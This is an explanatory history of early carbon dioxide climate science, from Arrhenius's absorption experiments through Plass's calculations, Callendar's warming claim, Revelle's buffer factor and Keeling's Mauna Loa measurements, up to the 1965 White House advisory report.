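Arrhenius began new experiments in 1900, in the laboratory of the German physicist Heinrich Rubens. As Arrhenius (1909) explained in *Die physikalischen Grundlagen der Kohlensäuretheorie der Klimaveränderungen*, he let an object at room temperature radiate towards one at −80 °C. This resembled the ground radiating towards cold upper air more closely than Koch's experiment, which used a source as hot as boiling water. Absorption kept rising as he added carbon dioxide, even beyond the amount in the whole atmosphere, and passed 30%. In his long paper of 1901 he also argued, correctly, that the upper layers of the atmosphere mattered most, that they held little water vapour, and that the absorption bands of carbon dioxide and water vapour did not fully overlap.

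Arrhenius's experiments had a weakness, however. He had added gas by raising the pressure in the tube, and Koch found in 1901 that carbon dioxide absorbs more strongly under pressure, so some of the rise in absorption that Arrhenius measured could have come from the pressure. Koch also argued that carbon dioxide in the air must absorb very weakly, because it makes up so little of the air's pressure. Ångström himself refuted this argument in 1908 by showing that the total pressure of all the gases matters. The weakness in Arrhenius's experiments remained, because adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere barely changes the total pressure.

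Rubens and his colleague Ladenburg produced better evidence in 1905. They found that the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere absorbs about 22.5% of the Earth's heat and that doubling the gas would increase this by about a tenth, so saturation was far from complete. They also warned against overrating the gas, because a 20% change in its amount could not by itself explain the ice ages, though Arrhenius replied that nobody had said it could.

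Arrhenius used their figures in a worked example. If carbon dioxide falls by 20%, the share of the ground's heat that the air lets through rises from 77.5% to 78.25%. He reduced the resulting cooling somewhat to allow for the heat that the outermost carbon dioxide sends to space, which he noted is small because that gas is much colder than the ground. He then nearly doubled the result to allow for the loss of water vapour, and arrived at a cooling of 1.44 °C. However, he had mistakenly written 78.5 for 78.25 in his working. With the correct figure, the cooling is about 1.07 °C, and carbon dioxide would have to fall by about 61%, rather than the 50% he gave, to bring on an ice age. He thus allowed for emission from high, cold air, but in this example he kept its share fixed and did not let the height from which heat escapes change with the amount of gas.

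The dispute continued among German-speaking geologists. In *Widerlegung der physikalischen Einwände gegen die Kohlensäuretheorie*, Arrhenius (1913) objected that his critics had used sources at 100 to 300 °C, which give off shorter wavelengths than the Earth does. This objection was stronger against some critics than against Koch, whose reading for the full tube was nearly correct. Ångström had also allowed for the long-wave band near 15 microns when he set his 16% ceiling. Arrhenius ended by suggesting that the matter was settled.

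In *Ueber die Arrhenius'sche Theorie der Eiszeiten*, the Marburg geologist Emanuel Kayser (1913) treated Arrhenius's theory as refuted. He took his account of the physics from his brother Heinrich, a physics professor in Bonn. He wrote that everyone who had experimented on absorption by carbon dioxide considered the theory inadequate, and that halving or doubling the amount of the gas would have no effect. He counted Rubens and Ladenburg among the theory's opponents. They had rejected carbon dioxide as the explanation of the ice ages, but by their own figures, doubling it would have had a clear effect on absorption.

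Both sides were arguing about the ice ages, so they mentioned the effect of burning coal only in passing. Arrhenius estimated in 1909 that burning coal warmed the Earth by 0.001 °C a year, too slowly for anyone to confirm in less than about a century. Scientists therefore could not settle the dispute with thermometers and had to rely on laboratory measurements.

### Hulburt and the 1951 *Compendium*

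In 1931 the American physicist E. O. Hulburt calculated the temperature of the air from newer absorption data. Counting radiation alone, he got a surface about 19 °C too hot, for the same reason as the layers in the table. He then added a rough allowance for convection and came within about 3 °C of the true average. With that allowance, doubling carbon dioxide warmed the surface by about 4 °C. According to the American Institute of Physics, nobody took notice of his result.

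Hulburt worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory and published in the *Physical Review*, which few meteorologists read. Physicists studied the absorption bands of carbon dioxide mostly for what they revealed about quantum mechanics. As Hulburt complained, they were not interested "in getting accurate absorption coefficients". Those who measured the gas and those who studied climate had little reason to read each other's work, and hardly anyone thought carbon dioxide was worth the effort. Weart and Pierrehumbert believe that scientists could have worked out the main points in the 1920s or 1930s if they had considered the question important.

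The English engineer Guy Callendar used the layer argument in 1938, but most meteorologists kept to the old view. In 1941 an official publication of the US Weather Bureau described the masking effect of water vapour as a "fatal blow" to the theory. In 1951, twenty years after Hulburt's paper, the American Meteorological Society published the *Compendium of Meteorology* as an authoritative survey of the field. In one chapter, the British climatologist C. E. P. Brooks wrote that the idea "was never widely accepted and was abandoned" once it was found that water vapour absorbs the same long-wave radiation as carbon dioxide. The American physicist Gilbert Plass thought the theory had probably been the leading explanation of climatic change around 1900. If he was right, Brooks understated its earlier support.

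### Sharper spectra and a computer

American military agencies paid for much of the research that reopened the question. During and after the Second World War, they wanted to know how infrared radiation travels through the air at the altitudes where bombers flew, because knowing this might help them detect enemy aircraft. New instruments showed that the broad bands recorded by older spectrographs were made up of thousands of narrow lines.

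At sea level, gas molecules collide so often that their absorption lines widen and run together. At low pressure the lines are narrow, and heat can pass through the gaps between them. Carbon dioxide's lines mostly fall in different places from water vapour's, so the apparent complete overlap came largely from crude instruments and measurements at sea-level pressure. Air at high altitude is also very dry, whereas carbon dioxide is almost evenly mixed at all heights.

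In 1952 the physicist Lewis Kaplan used a computer to show that more carbon dioxide must change the balance of radiation in the upper atmosphere. To find out how much the ground would warm, someone still had to add up the radiation at every height and across the whole absorption band.

Plass did this in his spare time from military research. He had studied infrared radiation at Johns Hopkins University with money from the US Office of Naval Research, and he got access to a large computer during a year's leave in Michigan. Plass (1956), in *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climatic Change*, described the calculation:

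- He took new laboratory measurements of the band from 12 to 18 microns and allowed for the way its lines change with temperature and pressure.
- The computer worked out the heat flowing up and down at every kilometre from the ground to 75 km, for three amounts of carbon dioxide.
- He then asked how much the ground would have to warm to restore the balance, assuming that each degree sends an extra 2.3 watts per square metre to space.

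In Plass's calculations, doubling carbon dioxide warmed the surface by 3.6 °C under clear skies and by 2.5 °C with average cloud. Halving it cooled the surface by 3.8 °C and 2.7 °C. Plass estimated that the calculated flows of heat were accurate to within 4%, but admitted that he could not determine the figure of 2.3 watts precisely until someone had studied the spectrum of water vapour in detail.

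Plass could now answer the old argument about water vapour with numbers. Where the absorption lines of two gases fall at random, the share of heat that passes through both is close to the product of the shares that pass through each. If water vapour lets through half the heat and carbon dioxide lets through 80%, the two together let through 40%. If more carbon dioxide cuts its own share to 60%, the total falls to 30%. Carbon dioxide stops mattering only where water vapour lets no heat through. Plass estimated that water vapour would reduce his temperature changes by no more than 20%, and that weaker carbon dioxide lines outside his range would offset at least part of that reduction.

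In *Carbon Dioxide and the Climate* (American Scientist, 1956), Plass also conceded that the saturation argument was partly right. The air is completely opaque within about one micron of the band's centre, so more carbon dioxide changes nothing there. But at hundreds of lines further out, the air blocks only part of the heat, and more carbon dioxide blocks more of it.

### What Plass left open

Plass had shown that arguments from the spectrum could not rule out the theory, but his estimate of the warming was less secure. He held water vapour and cloud cover fixed, although he expected changes in both to strengthen the effect, and he ignored the heat that rising air carries. He also could not say how much carbon dioxide the oceans would absorb, so he could not establish how soon the amount in the atmosphere might double.

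The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt compared Plass's numbers with modern ones in RealClimate's *The carbon dioxide theory of Gilbert Plass* (2010). Plass calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would trap 5.8 watts per square metre under average cloud, whereas the modern value is about 4. If water vapour, snow and clouds stay unchanged, modern physics gives about 1.2 °C of warming, less than half of Plass's 2.5 °C. His result is close to the current best estimate of 3 °C because he overestimated the direct effect but left out the processes that amplify it. Schmidt says Plass was right on the large questions but lucky with the figures.

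Kaplan noticed in 1960 that Plass had overestimated the cooling from halved carbon dioxide. He put the error at a factor of two or three, and concluded that the gas could play no part in the ice ages unless its amount changed about tenfold. He and Plass argued over the details in print the next year. Kaplan seems to have been closer on the direct effect, but he was wrong about the ice ages, partly because he too left out the amplifying processes. RealClimate found no sign that anyone resolved their technical differences. Later researchers settled the larger questions with faster computers, better spectra and samples of ancient air from ice.

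Plass suggested a test that did not depend on his exact figures. A rival theory, which attributed changes in climate to the Sun, predicted that the world would cool for some decades. Only the carbon dioxide theory predicted that warming would continue to the end of the century, more than forty years away.

The evidence available in 1900 gave good reason to doubt Arrhenius's numbers. His data were poor, Koch's main reading was nearly right, and the available spectra showed water vapour blocking the same heat that carbon dioxide absorbs. This meant that the size of the effect was unknown, but Ångström's followers took it as proof that there was no effect. They had measured how much heat a body of gas absorbs, when they needed to know how much heat leaves the top of the atmosphere. Physicists corrected the mistake with better theory and instruments before anyone had shown that carbon dioxide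 was warming the Earth. Callendar had claimed in 1938 that it was, but according to the American Institute of Physics, later research found that the warming up to 1940 was mainly natural.

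## Callendar, the oceans and the Keeling record, 1938 to 1960

In February 1938 Callendar, a steam engineer who studied climate in his spare time, told the Royal Meteorological Society in London that people were already warming the Earth by burning fuel. Arrhenius and Ekholm had expected such warming to take centuries or millennia. Callendar, who did his calculations by hand, thought he could already see it in thermometer readings.

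Callendar argued that carbon dioxide was increasing, that the increase should warm the ground, and that the world had warmed. Meteorologists doubted the first two points and attributed the third to chance. Most of them also believed that the sea would absorb whatever gas people released, an objection that took another twenty years to refute.

### Callendar's evidence

In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature*, Callendar (1938) estimated that people had added about 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air in half a century, and that three quarters of it was still there. The remaining amount is enough to raise the concentration by about 14 parts per million (ppm), or 14 more carbon dioxide molecules in every million molecules of air.

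Callendar needed old measurements to find the carbon dioxide level from which the rise had started, but most were bad. The atmospheric scientist Robert Charlson, reviewing the historian James Fleming's biography *The Callendar Effect*, says Callendar relied on one set taken at Kew, near London, between 1898 and 1900. Callendar concluded that the level was 274 ppm in 1900, and calculated 290 ppm for 1936. Air bubbles trapped in polar ice now show that both figures were about 20 ppm too low, but that the rise between them was about right.

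He then calculated how much more heat radiation the extra gas would send down to the ground, and from this estimated a warming of 0.003 °C a year, and about 2 °C if carbon dioxide doubled. His absorption data were probably better than those Arrhenius had used, but his calculation was cruder in other ways. *The Sky is Rising!*, a commentary in a 2011 collection edited by the climate scientists David Archer and Raymond Pierrehumbert, points out that Callendar held the air temperature fixed while the ground warmed. He also left out the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which Arrhenius had included.

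The temperature record was the best part of the paper. Callendar averaged readings from weather stations across the world and found that the land had warmed by about 0.005 °C a year over the previous half century. He also compared stations in cities with stations in the countryside, in case growing towns had warmed the thermometers, and found no difference.

*On increasing global temperatures* (Hawkins and Jones, 2013) compares Callendar's temperature series, which used 147 stations, with a modern record that draws on more than 2,000 stations by 1935. The two series rise together, and their year-to-year values have a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Hawkins and Jones note that as few as 50 well-spaced stations can give a reliable yearly average, so Callendar had enough, as he believed.

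### Why he welcomed the warming

Callendar ended the paper by writing that burning fossil fuel "is likely to prove beneficial to mankind in several ways". Farmers could grow crops further north, and plants would grow faster with more carbon dioxide. In any case, he added, "the return of the deadly glaciers should be delayed indefinitely".

Callendar's claim about glaciers is largely correct. Simulations suggest that releasing about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, less than one and a half times what people have released so far, would delay the next ice age by at least 100,000 years. But even without human emissions, that ice age was tens of thousands of years away. Callendar counted a benefit to people hundreds of generations in the future and did not weigh it against any harm to people living much sooner.

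By Callendar's own numbers, the warming would do little harm. He expected carbon dioxide to reach 314 to 317 ppm in 2000 and 373 to 396 ppm in 2200. At 2 °C per doubling, the 2200 level would make the world about 1 °C warmer than in 1900. A rise of 1 °C over three centuries might well have been a net gain, at least for northern countries.

The forecast failed because Callendar assumed, as Arrhenius had in 1896, that people would keep burning fuel at the same rate. The air held about 370 ppm of carbon dioxide in 2000. The concentration passed the lower end of his range for 2200 in 2002 and the upper end in 2013, nearly two centuries early. His valuation therefore depended on a mistake about how fast carbon dioxide would rise, which better radiation physics would not have corrected.

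It also depended on which effects he thought of. When a reader of Climate Lab Book (2013) quoted the closing passage with approval, Ed Hawkins replied that he agreed about northern crops and the ice age, but said Callendar had either not thought of rising seas and extreme heatwaves or not realised they would do harm. Like Arrhenius, Callendar did not campaign for burning more fuel.

### A coincidence, as it turned out

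The Society printed its members' comments with the paper. Sir George Simpson, who had long run Britain's Meteorological Office, objected that Callendar had ignored convection. Nautilus' *The Part-Time Climate Scientist* recounts that Simpson also thought it "rather a coincidence" that carbon dioxide and temperature had risen together. According to Physics World, he dismissed Callendar as a non-expert. Others questioned the old carbon dioxide measurements.

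Another objection was that extra cloud in a warmer world might reflect enough sunlight to cancel the warming. Callendar admitted that nobody could yet calculate this.

Simpson was mostly right about the coincidence. Hawkins and Jones attribute the early warming to a combination of a natural fluctuation within the climate system, recovery from large volcanic eruptions late in the nineteenth century, changes in the Sun, and human activity. Researchers still disagree about how much each contributed. *The Sky is Rising!* dates the point when human influence exceeded natural variability to as late as the 1970s.

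Measured temperatures had risen nearly twice as fast as Callendar's theory predicted, so even by his account something else was also causing warming. He still concluded that burning fuel was responsible for a large part of the rise. Hawkins and Jones think he was slightly lucky, because warming from carbon dioxide alone would have been much harder to detect.

Land temperatures stopped rising in the 1940s and fell slightly until about 1975, probably because particles from burning fuel reflected sunlight. Anyone who had accepted the theory because of the warming before 1940 had a reason to drop it, although the physics of carbon dioxide had not changed. Charlson thinks people might have believed Callendar if the cooling had not followed.

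Callendar's critics judged the evidence better than he did, but most went too far and concluded that carbon dioxide could not matter. The American Institute of Physics calls his error "a fortunate mistake" because it brought a neglected theory back into discussion and gave other scientists something to test.

### The sea as an equaliser

The objection about the sea was that it would absorb nearly all the carbon dioxide industry emitted, so burning fuel would hardly change the air. Sea water holds about fifty times as much carbon as the air. If new carbon dioxide divided between them in the same proportion, the air would keep one part in 51, or about 2%.

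In 1924 the American scientist Alfred Lotka wrote that "the sea acts as a vast equalizer", and estimated that it absorbs 95% of added carbon dioxide. According to Weart, in *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (1997), the Finnish chemist Kurt Buch still regarded absorption by the sea as the main objection to Callendar in 1955. Even Arrhenius, one of the theory's founders, had expected the sea to absorb five sixths of the carbon dioxide people added.

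The arithmetic reflected a broader belief that nature keeps itself in balance. On this view, if the sea did not absorb the excess carbon dioxide, plants would grow more and absorb it instead. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson wrote in 1948 that the carbon cycle's "self-regulating mechanisms" could cope with the carbon from fuel. The Earth had stayed habitable for hundreds of millions of years despite volcanoes and drifting continents, which was evidence that something kept conditions within bounds. But these natural processes had worked slowly, and few scientists asked whether they could keep up with industrial emissions.

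Lotka shared that confidence and approved of burning the world's fossil carbon, which he thought would carry humanity into "a safer harbor" of universal prosperity. Working from the rate of burning at the time, as Callendar did, he had calculated that fuel would take 500 years to double the carbon dioxide in the air even if the sea absorbed nothing.

Callendar replied to the ocean objection that only a thin layer of surface water touches the air. That layer would soon absorb all it could, and the deep water would take thousands of years to reach the surface. In 1938 he tried turnover times of 2,000 and 5,000 years, whereas a modern estimate is about 1,000. When a reviewer asked to see more of his reasoning about the carbon cycle, Callendar answered that his notes on it were eight times as long as the rest of the paper and that he had no room to print them. Nobody had measured the turnover,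 so his critics could just as reasonably assume that it was fast.

### Carbon-14 and two wrong answers

Scientists could begin to measure it in the 1950s using carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. Cosmic rays create carbon-14 high in the atmosphere, and half of any amount decays in about 5,700 years. Coal and oil are millions of years old, so they contain none. Burning them dilutes the carbon-14 in the air with ordinary carbon, and tree rings preserve a record of the dilution.

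In 1955 the chemist Hans Suess compared wood that trees had formed at different times over the past century. The newer wood contained a smaller share of carbon-14, which proved that carbon from fuel was reaching the air, but the dilution was barely 1%. If fuel had added 10% to the air's carbon dioxide and all of it had stayed there, the dilution would have been about 9%. Suess concluded that the oceans were taking up most of the carbon. About ten years later, better measurements showed a much larger dilution.

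In *The Effect of Fuel Combustion on the Amount of Carbon Dioxide*, a letter to the journal *Tellus*, Callendar (1957) tried to reconcile his figures with the conflicting carbon-14 evidence. He suggested that forests and soils might exchange carbon more slowly than others supposed. He also suspected that some of the high readings from the 1930s were a local effect of an unusually warm year in northern Europe, when dead plants would have decayed quickly.

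But new measurements from Scandinavia seemed to support Callendar. They averaged 326 ppm of carbon dioxide in 1955 and 1956, about 36 ppm above the best nineteenth-century averages. People had burned enough fuel since 1900 to add 35 ppm if all the carbon dioxide had stayed in the air. Callendar called the close match a remarkable coincidence and asked for more data before drawing a conclusion.

His caution was justified, because the Scandinavian average was about 10 ppm too high. About half the carbon from fuel was staying in the air, but one group of data suggested that the sea absorbed nearly all of it, and the other that the sea absorbed none.

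### The buffer factor

Roger Revelle, who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, had studied the chemistry of sea water since the 1930s. In the 1950s he had practical reasons to ask how quickly the oceans mix. The American government was testing nuclear weapons in the Pacific, and officials wanted to know where the fallout went and whether they could bury nuclear waste on the sea floor.

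In a 1957 paper, Revelle and Suess used carbon-14 to estimate that a molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the air for about ten years before it enters the sea. Other researchers, working separately, got similar results. They also estimated that the oceans turn over completely in several hundred years. This seemed at first to confirm the ocean objection, and Revelle and Suess wrote that the sea must have absorbed most of the carbon dioxide from fuel.

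However, Revelle had noticed that the chemistry of sea water weakened this conclusion. Most of the carbon dioxide that dissolves in the sea reacts with carbonate, another form of dissolved carbon, to make a third form called bicarbonate. Only the small part that stays as dissolved gas can escape back into the air, which is why sea water can hold so much carbon. But each addition uses up some of the limited carbonate and leaves more bicarbonate, so a larger share of the next addition stays as gas.

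The buffer factor, which is about 10, measures this resistance. It is the percentage rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide divided by the percentage rise in carbon dissolved in surface sea water, once air and water are in balance. The table gives an example for typical surface water containing 2,000 units of dissolved carbon, after carbon dioxide in the air has risen by 10%.

| Form of carbon | Before | After | Change |
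|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolved carbon dioxide gas | 10 | 11 | +10% |
| Bicarbonate | 1,780 | 1,811 | +2% |
| Carbonate | 210 | 198 | −6% |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,020 | +1% |

The dissolved gas has to rise by 10% to match the air, but it makes up only one part in 200 of the carbon in the water. The rest rises much less, because the electric charges in the water must still balance and the ratio of bicarbonate squared to the product of dissolved gas and carbonate must stay constant. The water therefore reaches balance with the air after taking up about a tenth of the carbon that simple proportion would suggest. The example also allows for boron, which supplies some of the charge. Without it, the total carbon would rise by only about 0.7%.

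What this means for the air depends on how much water has had time to respond. Suppose that water holds *m* times as much carbon as the air, and call the buffer factor *B*. For each 1% that the air gains, the water gains 1/*B* per cent of a store *m* times as large. The share of any added carbon that stays in the air is then

**1 / (1 + m/B)**

| Water that has responded | Carbon in it, compared with the air | Share left in the air by simple proportion | Share left in the air if B = 10 |
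|---|---|---|---|
| Surface layer | about the same | 50% | 91% |
| A tenth of the ocean | 5 times | 17% | 67% |
| The whole ocean | 50 times | 2% | 17% |

The last figure is one sixth, exactly what Arrhenius expected to remain, so his number was right for a fully mixed ocean. (The formula holds only for modest additions, since *B* itself grows as the water takes up more carbon. Over many thousands of years, reactions with sediments and rocks remove still more.)

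Revelle did not at first see how much his finding mattered. Weart examined Revelle's papers and found that he had taped the paragraph on the buffer onto the draft as an afterthought. The paragraph nearly contradicts the rest of the paper. Revelle had told his collaborators privately that 80% of the added carbon dioxide would stay in the air, but the published text kept the statement that the sea had absorbed most of it.

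### Fast exchange, slow mixing

Other scientists missed the point too. In 1958 Callendar cited the paper but admitted that he did not understand why the oceans were taking up so little carbon dioxide. The Swedish meteorologists Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson explained the reason clearly in 1959, and for some years colleagues cited them for the discovery instead of Revelle.

The sea constantly exchanges carbon dioxide molecules with the air, but this does not mean it stores more of them. A molecule from a chimney may well enter the water within ten years, but another usually comes out to replace it, so the amount in the air hardly changes. To store more carbon, the sea has to carry it down into deep water and bring up water that has not yet been exposed to the extra gas, which takes centuries.

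This also resolved most of the conflict over carbon-14. When a molecule of carbon dioxide from fuel enters the sea, the one that replaces it in the air usually comes with the sea's normal share of carbon-14. This exchange restores carbon-14 to the air without reducing the amount of carbon dioxide, so trees can show only a small dilution of carbon-14 even when total carbon dioxide has risen considerably. Bolin and Bischof (1970) credit Bolin and Eriksson with showing that the wood measurements were compatible with a larger build-up in the air than Revelle and Suess had allowed. Bolin told the American National Academy of Sciences in 1959 that carbon dioxide had probably risen by about 8% in a century, compared with the usual figure of 2% (report reprinted in Science News' *Science Past from the issue of May 9, 1959*).

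The two papers also differed about the future. Revelle at first assumed that industry would keep emitting carbon dioxide at a constant rate, and calculated that the concentration would level off after a few centuries at no more than 40% above its old value. It passed that level in the 2010s, about sixty years after he published. He did add that warming might become significant within decades if fuel use kept growing exponentially, but he had not worked out that case.

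Arrhenius, Lotka, Callendar and Revelle had all assumed in their calculations that fossil fuels would be burned at a constant rate. Bolin and Eriksson instead assumed exponential growth, and forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would rise by about 25% by 2000. Nobody had previously predicted such a fast increase, and Bolin suggested that the effect on climate "might be radical". The actual rise from the middle of the nineteenth century to 2000 was about 30%.

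### Why nobody expected to see the rise

By then the remaining question was whether carbon dioxide was increasing, and most experts thought it would take decades to find out. Published measurements ranged from under 200 ppm near the North Pole to over 350 ppm over the continents. Nineteenth-century observers had found more of the gas near a flock of sheep and less in London on a bank holiday.

In the mid-1950s Scandinavian scientists set up a network of 15 stations to measure carbon dioxide, and their readings differed by as much as a factor of two. At the Finnish stations the average for July to September was 349 ppm in 1955 and 322 ppm in 1956. The Swedish meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby, who had promoted such measurements, wrote that it seemed "almost hopeless" to get reliable estimates from limited areas, and thought they would require simultaneous measurements at many places over many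 years.

A little statistics shows why that was reasonable. Suppose yearly averages scatter by an amount *s* around a steady rise. After *n* years, the standard error of the estimated rise, a measure of its uncertainty, is

**s × √(12 / (n³ − n))**

If atmospheric CO2 is rising by 0.7 ppm a year, the estimated rise reaches twice its standard error after 22 years of measurements with a scatter of 10 ppm, but after only three years with a scatter of 0.3 ppm. The experts were right to expect a wait of decades with the old methods, but much of the scatter came from how they analysed the air and where they collected it.

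### What Keeling did differently

Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide in 1955 as a young chemist at the California Institute of Technology. He collected air in glass flasks, froze out the carbon dioxide with liquid nitrogen and measured its pressure with a column of mercury. Each sample took more than an hour. Keeling (1978) recalled in *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2* that he often sampled among dense vegetation, where he expected the readings to vary most, but they kept returning to about 315 ppm around midday, when the air was well mixed.

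To find out why, he went to places with few plants. In June 1955 he measured 316.2 ppm in a forest in Yosemite National Park and 315.9 ppm over bare ground a few miles away. At 3,500 metres in California's White Mountains the level barely changed over five days. He concluded that the air had a steady background level of carbon dioxide, at least along the American west coast, and that local sources had obscured it elsewhere.

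If Keeling was right, a few very precise instruments in remote places would be more useful than a large network of rough ones. He proposed an infrared gas analyser, which could continuously measure the carbon dioxide in air by how much heat radiation the air absorbed. Early in 1956 he explained the plan to Harry Wexler, head of research at the US Weather Bureau, in a 15-minute interview. Wexler decided to back measurements on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, using money he hoped to get from the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that began in 1957.

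This was a gamble because Keeling had never tested the analyser, its makers did not claim it was accurate enough, and the available data suggested that such precision was pointless. Rossby was openly sceptical. Revelle hired Keeling at Scripps but preferred to collect air from ships and aircraft, as he wanted a "baseline" for comparison with measurements 10 or 20 years later. He delayed Keeling's trip to Hawaii by not signing the travel orders.

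In March 1958, Wexler sent someone other than Keeling to install the instrument. Its first day's reading was within 1 ppm of Keeling's prediction, a match he later called an accident. The readings then rose and fell, and stopped during power failures, and Keeling feared they would be hopelessly erratic. By the second year he could see a regular cycle in which carbon dioxide peaked in May, fell as northern plants grew over the summer, and climbed again as they decayed.

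Keeling also had to decide which readings to trust. About half the Mauna Loa records showed traces of volcanic vents, local burning, or air that had blown up the slope past vegetation. He used readings from periods when the wind came down the mountain or strongly from the side and the carbon dioxide level held steady for several hours. At one Antarctic station he removed spikes caused by the station's own fuel. This selection could have biased the results, but measurements from the South Pole, aircraft and Arctic ice floes followed the same orderly pattern.

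### The 1960 result

In *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere*, Keeling (1960) reported that wherever he had more than a year of data, carbon dioxide levels were higher in the second year than in the first. They rose by about 1.3 ppm a year at the South Pole, where the record was longest, and by 0.5 to 1.2 ppm a year over the northern Pacific.

If all the carbon dioxide from burning fuel stayed in the air, its concentration would be expected to rise by 1.4 ppm a year. The rise measured at the South Pole was very close to this, but Keeling warned against concluding that the oceans were absorbing almost nothing. The seasonal swing in the northern hemisphere was several times larger than the yearly rise, so a small change in plant growth or decay could have hidden absorption by the oceans. His Pacific figures implied that between about 36% and 86% of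 the gas had stayed in the air.

The warning was justified. Researchers found in the 1970s that an unusual natural release of carbon dioxide, linked to the periodic Pacific warming called El Niño, had exaggerated the rise of 1959 and 1960. By early 1962, with four years of data from Mauna Loa, Keeling could calculate that about half the carbon dioxide from burning fuel was accumulating in the air.

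In 1978 he described this as a victory for Revelle and Suess, because it showed that something was removing a large share of the gas. It did not support their stronger statement that the sea had taken most of the gas, and it disproved the belief that the sea would take nearly all of it. The Antarctic programme soon closed for lack of money. The measurements on Mauna Loa continued after a short break, and each year's average was higher than the last.

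## How warming came to be seen as harm, and the first official advice, 1956 to 1983

Keeling's measurements showed that carbon dioxide was rising, but not that the rise was harmful. Many people had welcomed the milder winters of the early twentieth century, and Weart quotes a *Saturday Evening Post* article that looked forward to "vast new food-producing areas" in the north. By 1965, scientists advising the White House were calling carbon dioxide an invisible pollutant. The remedy they suggested was to scatter reflecting particles on the sea, and their conclusions did not mention burning less fuel.

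### From a welcome change to a problem

In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that it was "not immediately obvious" whether a general warming would do harm or good, or to which regions, because it would alter sea levels, rainfall and much else. He thought carbon dioxide might already have warmed the world by about 1 °F (0.6 °C), but he was more interested in changing the climate on purpose. He argued that people could melt ice fields by spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over them, for roughly what it had cost to build the railways. He worried less about warming itself than about governments using control of the climate as a weapon.

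Plass was less neutral a year later, when he wrote in American Scientist that a rise of perhaps 4 °C would bring a tropical climate to most of the Earth. The American Institute of Physics quotes his warning of "a serious problem to future generations", though he did not expect the problem for several centuries. Plass predicted 1.1 °C of warming per century if people kept burning fuel at the 1950s rate. That was several times the pace that either Arrhenius in 1896 or Callendar had expected, so Plass had reason to judge warming differently even if he wanted the same things from a climate as they did.

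Revelle gave officials a more ambiguous account. All Our Yesterdays' *Roger Revelle sexes up the dossier to House Committee on Appropriations* (2025) reproduces his testimony of 8 February 1956, when he was trying to persuade Congress to pay for ocean research. Revelle said that people were burning fuel faster and faster, and that by 2010 they would have added about 1,700 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air, some 70% of what it already held. But he told the committee that "nobody knows what this will do". He then described an Arctic Ocean open to Russian and Alaskan shipping, with coasts where people could live. Apart from the help to Russia, this sounds more like a list of opportunities than the warning later writers often call it. Revelle knew that emissions were growing fast, but this alone did not lead him to call the result harmful.

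The U.S. Naval Institute (1958) published an article on rising seas, which warned that human productivity might be preparing "a natural disaster unprecedented in civilized times". The next year Plass predicted in *Scientific American* that the world would warm by more than 3 °F by 2000, and remarked only that this would test his theory. According to Weart, the magazine's editors added a photograph of factory smoke with a caption saying that man "upsets the balance of natural processes". Scientists in the 1940s had cited the balance of nature as a reason to ignore carbon dioxide, but it had now become a reason to worry about it.

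In 1962 the Russian climate scientist Mikhail Budyko calculated from the exponential growth of industry that drastic global warming could come within about a century, but few people noticed.

The growth of emissions was the best reason to change one's mind about warming, since the forecasts that had made it look mild assumed constant fuel use. The worry about ice and sea level was also sound in principle, but the early estimates were much too high.

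A new view of nature also had a large influence, although it was not evidence about the climate. The American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes* describes how, by the early 1970s, many people had come to see big technologies more as transgressions than as progress. When a disastrous flood followed a government rainmaking operation in South Dakota in 1972, residents sued, and somebody shot at a cloud-seeding aircraft. People who objected in principle to meddling with the weather were bound to dislike man-made warming whether it was good or bad for them, so their agreement added little to the case that it was harmful.

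### The 1965 report

The President's Science Advisory Committee gave the first official advice in *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), a survey of pollution that covered sewage, pesticides and junked cars as well as carbon dioxide. Revelle chaired the group that wrote the appendix on carbon dioxide. The group also included Keeling, the geochemists Wallace Broecker and Harmon Craig, and the meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky.

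The group started from Keeling's data, which showed that carbon dioxide had risen by 1.36% between 1958 and 1963. They used fuel statistics to confirm that about half of the gas from burning fuel was staying in the air. They then calculated how different rates of growth in fuel use would affect the level of carbon dioxide by 2000, assuming that the same proportion would remain.

| Yearly growth in fuel use after 1959 | Carbon dioxide released since 1860, as a share of the amount in the air in 1950 | Resulting rise by 2000 |
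|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 14% |
| 3.2% (the average of the past century) | 42% | 21% |
| 5% (the average for 1954 to 1962) | nearly 60% | 30% |

For the rest of the appendix, the group used a rise of 25% over the nineteenth-century level, based on a United Nations projection of energy needs. The one short passage on climate in the main report changed this to "about 25% more CO2 in our atmosphere than at present". By the group's own estimate, the air already held 7% more than in the middle of the nineteenth century, so their figure implied a rise of only about 17% from 1965. The actual rise was about 30% from the nineteenth century and 15% from 1965, so the appendix was slightly too low and the main report clearly too high.

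The group could say much less about temperature. They took their figures from a 1963 calculation by the German meteorologist Fritz Möller, which implied that 25% more carbon dioxide would warm the surface by between 0.6 °C and 4 °C. The low figure applies if the amount of water vapour in the air stays constant, and the high figure if relative humidity stays constant. Möller had ignored the heat that rising air carries, so the group thought he had probably overestimated the warming. Today's best estimate of climate sensitivity implies about 1 °C of warming for a 25% rise. The group were surer about the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, which they expected to cool by about 2 °C at a height of 30 km and 4 °C at 40 km. Scientists have since found that the stratosphere is cooling, which a brighter Sun would not explain.

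They also rejected Callendar's claim that the warming up to 1940 came from burning fuel. Carbon dioxide from fuel had risen by only about 4% by then. After 1940 the world cooled by about 0.1 °C, although more than 40% of the total increase in carbon dioxide came in those years. They concluded that natural variation had at least partly hidden any effect.

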